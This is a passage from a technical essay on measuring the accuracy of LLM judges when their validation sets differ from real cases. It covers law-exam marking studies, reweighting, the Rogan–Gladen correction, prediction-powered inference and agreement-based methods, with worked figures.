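This is still a counterexample, because the reviewed verdicts came from the competition itself rather than an easier gold set. The judge probably succeeded because the criteria had already settled most of the difficult questions. Their author tested them on GPT-5.4 while writing them, and kept them few "to keep judging easy". One question was whether a system that only removes duplicate data for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The criterion required a clear no and stated that "not necessarily" should fail. Answers failed it in 45 of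 48 verdicts, but a judge can apply that rule without knowing the law.

Written criteria help judges in the same way that human references helped them on finance questions they could not solve. But criteria are just as unlikely to exist for new questions from users. An answer that meets every criterion will also pass even if it contains false claims.

### Law examinations in Poland and Brazil

A judge can have the right answers and still mark very differently from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. Each model wrote a legal judgment on the same case. The official examining committee marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the official criteria and a list of correct answers.

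| Author of the script | Committee, total out of 100 | GPT-4o, total out of 100 | Committee, use of legal provisions out of 30 | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three scripts that the committee failed. Its marks also spanned only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's. Subtracting a fixed amount from each mark to correct for leniency would therefore not have made the two sets match.

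Lack of knowledge is not the whole explanation, because at least here GPT-4o found a mistake but underestimated how serious it was. The case depended partly on Article 107 of the procurement law, under which the buyer should have asked a bidder to correct its documents. Bielik's script relied on the wrong paragraph of that article. GPT-4o called this a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points, whereas the committee thought Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue.

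These scripts were probably hard to mark because they were so fluent. Karp and colleagues report that even the committee at first thought they were legally sound. But three scripts on one case are very little evidence, and the committee knew that AI had written them. GPT-4o also had no earlier validation score on this task, so the study shows a large disagreement with experts but cannot show a decline from a previously good result.

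A similar experiment in Brazil had a better outcome. Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to mark human candidates' scripts from the national bar exam, and o1's marks correlated strongly with the examiners'. They had also tried GPT-4o, but rejected it because it gave marks outside the permitted range and added them up wrongly. The better judge and the more detailed marking scheme may each explain some of the difference between the two studies. The Brazilian scheme listed the points for each element of an answer, whereas the Polish criteria were broad headings such as "factual analysis".

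The Brazilian scripts also differed in that they all came from candidates who had passed, with at least 6 marks out of 10. A strong correlation within that narrow range is good evidence that o1 can rank competent scripts. It does not rule out the error GPT-4o made in Poland, because the sample contained no hopeless scripts to which o1 could have given 8 out of 10.

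## Ways to correct for case mix, and where they fail

Researchers have four main ways to deal with a gold set whose cases differ from the target cases. They can draw a better sample, reweight the existing one, adjust a judge's results for its known error rates, or infer accuracy without an answer key from how often evaluators agree. Scoring judges against the spread of human labels, giving them reference answers, and repairing faulty answer keys can also improve a validation, but they do not change its mix of cases.

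### Drawing gold items from the target cases

The most direct remedy is to draw gold items at random from the target cases and pay experts to settle every one. On average the sample then has the right case mix, so nobody needs to define or measure difficulty. For the evaluator in the earlier example, which is right on about 74.5% of the target cases, 73 labels would give a margin of error of ±10 points, and about 290 would give ±5 points. At 90 minutes each, the average for marking a Hard2Verify solution, 290 labels would take about 435 hours.

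Random sampling requires a list of all the cases. Anyone who already uses a judge can keep such a list, but hospitals rarely have one, so medical researchers usually enrol consecutive patients instead, taking everyone who meets the criteria during a fixed period. Pavlou and colleagues say this prevents "picking and choosing". In one study of consecutive patients, emergency clinicians' ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not enrol consecutive patients reported 100% sensitivity and 92% to 100% specificity. Those studies may have left out complex cases, patients who were hard to scan and ambiguous results, although the people scanning may also have been more skilled.

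Random sampling fails if experts cannot settle some of the cases. Dropping those cases is consensus filtering again, and leaves the evaluator's accuracy on them unknown. The sample also goes out of date when the target cases change, for example when a new model starts writing the answers.

Medicine has two checklists that help readers spot a poor sample. STARD, the Standards for the Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy studies, lists what authors should report so that readers can compare the patients, the test and the reference standard with their own practice. According to Elie and Coste, it also endorses reporting how accuracy varies between groups of patients. QUADAS-2, the second version of the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies tool, helps reviewers judge a study's risk of bias in four areas. The last column of the table adapts them to gold sets.

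| QUADAS-2 area | Question about a medical study | Equivalent question about a gold set |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did researchers enrol consecutive or random patients? | Did the items come at random from the target cases? |
| Test under study | Did readers work without knowing the diagnosis, using a cut-off fixed in advance? | Did the team fix the judge's prompt and threshold before seeing its score? |
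| Reference standard | Is it accurate, and did those applying it not know the test result? | Did experts label items without seeing the judge's verdicts? |
| Flow and timing | Did all patients get the same reference standard, and did all of them count in the results? | Did experts settle every sampled item, and did every item count? |

The last row covers a mistake that is easy to make with judges. If experts check only the cases that a test marks as positive, they will find its false alarms but few of its misses, so its sensitivity will look too high and its specificity too low. A team makes the same mistake if it reviews only the answers a judge has flagged. Checklists can expose such problems, but they can't be used to work out what the accuracy would have been without those problems.

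### Reweighting an existing gold set

A team with a gold set can sort its items into difficulty bands, measure accuracy in each band, and weight each band by its share of the target cases. In the worked example, this gives 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 74.5%, which is the correct figure. But each hard item then counts eight times as much, because hard cases make up 5% of the gold set and 40% of the target cases. With 1,000 gold items, of which 50 are hard, the margin of error rises from 1.8 points to 5.9. A random sample of about 210 target cases would give the same precision.

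A team that chose items by band from the start, giving about half its labels to hard cases, a third to medium ones and a sixth to easy ones, would need only about 165 labels for the same margin. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, recommend sampling by band for this reason, and expect the largest gains where an automatic judge's accuracy differs between bands.

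*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives two conditions under which reweighting is exact. Cases with the same measured features must have the same chance of being correct in both sets, and every kind of target case must also occur in the gold set. The paper's experiments tested a related question, whether an adjustment to a judge's stated confidence still works on a new task. Weighting cases by the words in the questions failed on real tasks, apparently because the words did not capture the relevant differences.

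Using a few labels from the new task worked better. An adjustment fitted to 16 cases from that task had a harm rate of 0.09 (presumably the share of trials in which it made the judge's probabilities worse), compared with 0.34 for one fitted to another task. Part of the gain may come from using one parameter instead of two. Each test also used only 24 cases.

The second condition fails completely if the gold set has no hard items. In the worked example, the easy and medium bands would contribute 52.5 points of accuracy and the hard band could add anything from 0 to 40, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 52.5% to 92.5%. Ignoring the hard band and reweighting the other two would give 87.5%. Extending the drop from 95% on easy cases to 80% on medium cases in a straight line would predict 65% on hard cases and 78.5% overall. That is closer to the true figure but still too high, and the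 prediction couldn't be tested against a gold set with no hard items.

### Measuring difficulty without a key

Reweighting also requires a measure of difficulty that works on target cases, whose answers nobody knows yet. Each of the usual measures has a weakness:

| Measure | How it works without a key | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model solve rates | Several models answer the question, and the share giving the most common answer stands in for the solve rate | A question on which models share a misconception looks easy |
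| Disagreement | Several people or judges label the case | Ambiguous cases look difficult, and shared mistakes look like easy cases |
| Expert rating | Experts say how hard the case seems, without settling it | Experts do not notice every trap |

The measures also agree only loosely with actual errors or with one another, as the earlier results for fingerprint examiners, pathologists and annotators of biomedical text showed. Those results come from different tasks, so they do not show which measure is best.

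Reweighting by a rough measure of difficulty can leave most of the error in place. Suppose an evaluator is right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and that 10% of gold items but half of the target cases are hard. It will score 91% on the gold set and 75% on the target cases. If the difficulty measure puts 80% of cases in the correct band, reweighting lowers the estimate only to 88%, which removes about a sixth of the overstatement. Most of the gold items labeled hard are easy items placed in the wrong band, so the evaluator's accuracy on them is 83% instead of 55%.

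### Correcting the observed rate

Often the goal is not to find the judge's accuracy but to use its verdicts to estimate something else, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the equivalent medical problem, estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If p is the true share of correct answers, a judge with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp will accept a share

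q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The judge in the opening example accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. With those rates, an observed score of 48% is corrected to (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 30%, the true figure.

The formula fails if the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between the gold set and the target cases. Suppose they are 0.95 and 0.90 on the gold set but 0.75 and 0.70 in the field, and that 30% of answers are correct. The judge will accept 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 43.5%, of the answers. The correction with the gold-set values gives (0.435 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 39.4%. It has removed only 4 of the 13.5 points of error, and a larger gold set would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The same judge gives these results at other true rates:

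| True share correct | Judge accepts | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.5% | 28.8% |
| 30% | 43.5% | 39.4% |
| 60% | 57.0% | 55.3% |
| 90% | 70.5% | 71.2% |

At 60% the correction makes the estimate slightly worse. Differences between models also shrink to about half their true size, so a real gap of 30 points would look like 16.

None of these results looks suspicious, but a larger mismatch can produce impossible ones. With the rates that Elie and Coste reported for cervical smears, correcting routine screening results with the referral clinic's sensitivity and specificity would give a disease rate of −58%. Correcting the clinic's results with the routine screening figures would give 104%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents carrying out transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing although people confirmed 23 defects.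 When q is zero, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less for any specificity, so it cannot account for the defects in such a batch.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's sensitivity on 70 pairs and its specificity on 94, then used the formula to correct the classifier's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The paper's intervals allow for the small labelled samples, but it acknowledges that the method also requires both rates to be constant across all the pairs.

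Lee and colleagues, who adapted the formula for language-model judges, describe it as unbiased when the calibration set (the labelled cases used to measure the judge's errors) differs from the test set. This holds only when the sets differ in their share of correct answers and not in other ways that affect the judge's accuracy. They acknowledge that the judge's error rates on correct answers and on wrong answers must each be the same in both sets, and that differences in length, style or prompt type could violate this. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for different kinds of answer, which again requires labelled examples of each kind.

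If the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity in the field are uncertain, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single figure. With sensitivity between 0.75 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.70 and 0.90, an observed rate of 43.5% is compatible with true rates from 21% to 52%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on a judge's error rates into the estimate, but those limits still have to be right for the cases being judged.

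### Using the same calibration for two models

Comparing models makes the problem worse if the judge's error rates differ between them. Fiedler found the ranking reversal on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge Mistral Large was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen. A sum of 1 means that the verdicts carry no information.

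Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so when that number is small, a small mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for the gap then ran from −64 to +53 points.

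Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and not sharing a calibration between models when the sums of the two measures differ clearly. This check is useful, but a shared calibration can pass it and still mislead. In mathematics the sums did not differ clearly and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind with apparent confidence. The check also requires labelled answers from every model, so sharing a calibration saves much less labelling than intended.

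### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does not estimate sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average verdict on the target cases and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = share accepted among target cases − (share accepted − share correct) among labelled cases

In the worked example of a failure, labelling a random sample of target cases would show, on average, that the judge's acceptance rate is 13.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 43.5% gives the true rate of 30%. The method doesn't require knowing why the judge errs or which cases are hard for it.

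It does need labelled cases that represent the target cases. On a gold set where 30% of answers are correct and the judge has its lower error rates, the judge's acceptance rate is only 5.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 38%. If 80% of the gold answers are correct, the acceptance rate is 2 points too low and the corrected estimate is 45.5%, which is worse than no correction. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 39.4% with either gold set because it allows for a different share of correct answers, but neither method allows for the target cases being harder.

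Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two methods assuming that the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases, and left errors that vary with difficulty to future work. With 10% of the comparisons labelled for three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen formula were 76 to 96 points wide. Intervals from a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which relies less on the judge when it is weak, were 27 to 30 points wide.

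That is a large improvement, but each calibration set had only about 41 to 49 labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. The judges' verdicts therefore seem to have added little or nothing. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat a direct estimate from the same labels. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can save labels. Many judges exceed that accuracy on easy cases, but the judges in the experiments on hard cases described earlier often did not, so the correction saves the fewest labels on hard cases, where labels cost the most.

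### Estimating accuracy without a key

Some methods try to infer accuracy from agreement alone. Suppose that three judges make independent errors, and that each is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, their rate of agreement is

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

With three judges there are three such equations and three unknowns:

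(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If the judges are better than chance and their rates of agreement are 74%, 66% and 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, which can be calculated without knowing any of the right answers.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, which statisticians call a latent-class model because the true category of each case is hidden. It starts with a guess at each case's answer, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each evaluator's error rates as if the guesses were right. It then recalculates the probable answer to each case, giving more weight to the better evaluators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

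Differences in difficulty make this method overstate accuracy even if judges never copy one another. Suppose that every judge is right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and that 40% of cases are hard. Their true accuracy is 79%. They agree on 74.5% of cases, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 85%. The estimate is too high because the judges tend to be right together on the easy cases, which raises their agreement.

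Whitehill and colleagues addressed this in 2009 by giving each case its own difficulty. In their model,

P(evaluator is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the evaluator's ability and β is higher for easier cases. As a case gets harder, β approaches zero and even a good evaluator's chance of being right falls to 50%. But β cannot be negative, so the chance for an evaluator with positive ability never falls below 50%. The model can describe hard cases on which evaluators guess, but not ones that mislead them all.

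Misleading cases distort the estimates most. If three judges share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 20% of cases, and each is independently right on 90% of the rest, each judge's true accuracy is 72%. Any two of them agree on 85.6% of cases, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 92%. Adding more judges with the same misconception would not change the estimate. Whitehill's model would probably class the misleading cases as easy, because all the judges give the same answer.

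*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows the problem on hard questions. Li pooled 38 judges' verdicts on JudgeBench with several methods. A majority vote was right 70.4% of the time and the Dawid–Skene model 70.9%, but the Dawid–Skene model was also badly overconfident. It scored 1.68 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, where lower is better and giving every answer a 50% chance would score 0.69. Another method measured each judge's accuracy on labelled pairs and weighted each vote by the log odds that the judge was right. That is the best weighting if judges err independently, but it still scored 1.23, so poor estimates of accuracy were not the only fault. Dawid–Skene and the weighted vote both treat the judges as independent, but the judges came from nine families of related models.

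Li also reports that rescaling the pooled score with labelled data raises accuracy from about 74% to over 99%. Rescaling a single score could hardly raise accuracy that much, so the result is probably an artefact. This does not affect the figures for the unadjusted methods.

Mistakes in human labels cause the same problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity for known human error rates, provided that people and the judge err independently given the true answer. On a hard question, a person and the judge may rely on the same misleading source, and the correction would then count their shared mistake in the judge's favor.

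### Ranking and screening without labels

Ranking models takes less information than estimating their accuracy. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be learned from each judge's scores alone, given unlimited data but no right answers. If a judge only accepts or rejects answers, is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, the model with more accepted answers is the better one, although its true accuracy remains unknown. If the judge uses three or more score levels, even the ranking can be impossible to determine. Two models may differ mainly in how many middling scores they receive, and without the right answers nobody knows how many of those scores should have been higher or lower.

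Equal error rates are a strong assumption, since judges often miss more errors by stronger authors. Vossler and colleagues therefore vary their assumptions about the judge and check how much the ranking changes. This shows which conclusions depend on the assumptions, but finding out which assumptions are true requires labels.

Agreement between judges is more useful for finding faulty judges than for measuring good ones. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They checked for missing and constant scores, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, and looked for favouritism towards related models. The checks found answers that had been cut short. They also found that one commercial judge had warned of invented facts where no other judge agreed.

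Two of the local judges passed the comparison on six of seven measures. Passing meant only that the study detected no difference between their agreement with the commercial judges and the commercial judges' agreement with each other. DeShong and colleagues warn that judges can agree and still share a bias. They propose a final comparison with experts but had not carried it out, so the screening identifies which judges are worth comparing with experts but does not measure their accuracy on hard cases.

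### Costs and suitable uses

| Situation | Suitable remedy | Cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can settle the target cases | Random sample | Dozens to hundreds of expert labels | Unsettled cases, and later changes in the case mix |
| The gold set has items in every difficulty band | Reweighting, with extra labels for hard cases | Fewer new labels, plus a difficulty measure for every case | A poor difficulty measure |
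| The judge is accurate and the aim is to estimate a model's score | Prediction-powered inference with a random labelled sample | A labelled sample for each model | Little gain if the judge is weak |
| Only the share of correct answers has changed | Rogan–Gladen formula | No new labels | Any change in the judge's error rates |
| No labels are available yet | Screening by agreement | Several unrelated judges | Shared mistakes |

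The cheaper remedies all rely on assumptions that only labels from the target cases can check, but a small sample of labels can be enough. To test whether the evaluator in the worked example keeps its gold-set accuracy of 90.8% on the target cases, a team could have experts label 50 randomly chosen cases and count the evaluator's mistakes. The chance of nine or more mistakes would be about 4% if the accuracy were still 90.8%, but about 90% at the true accuracy of 74.5%. Fifty labels are too few to measure the new accuracy precisely, but they are usually enough to show that a gap this large exists.
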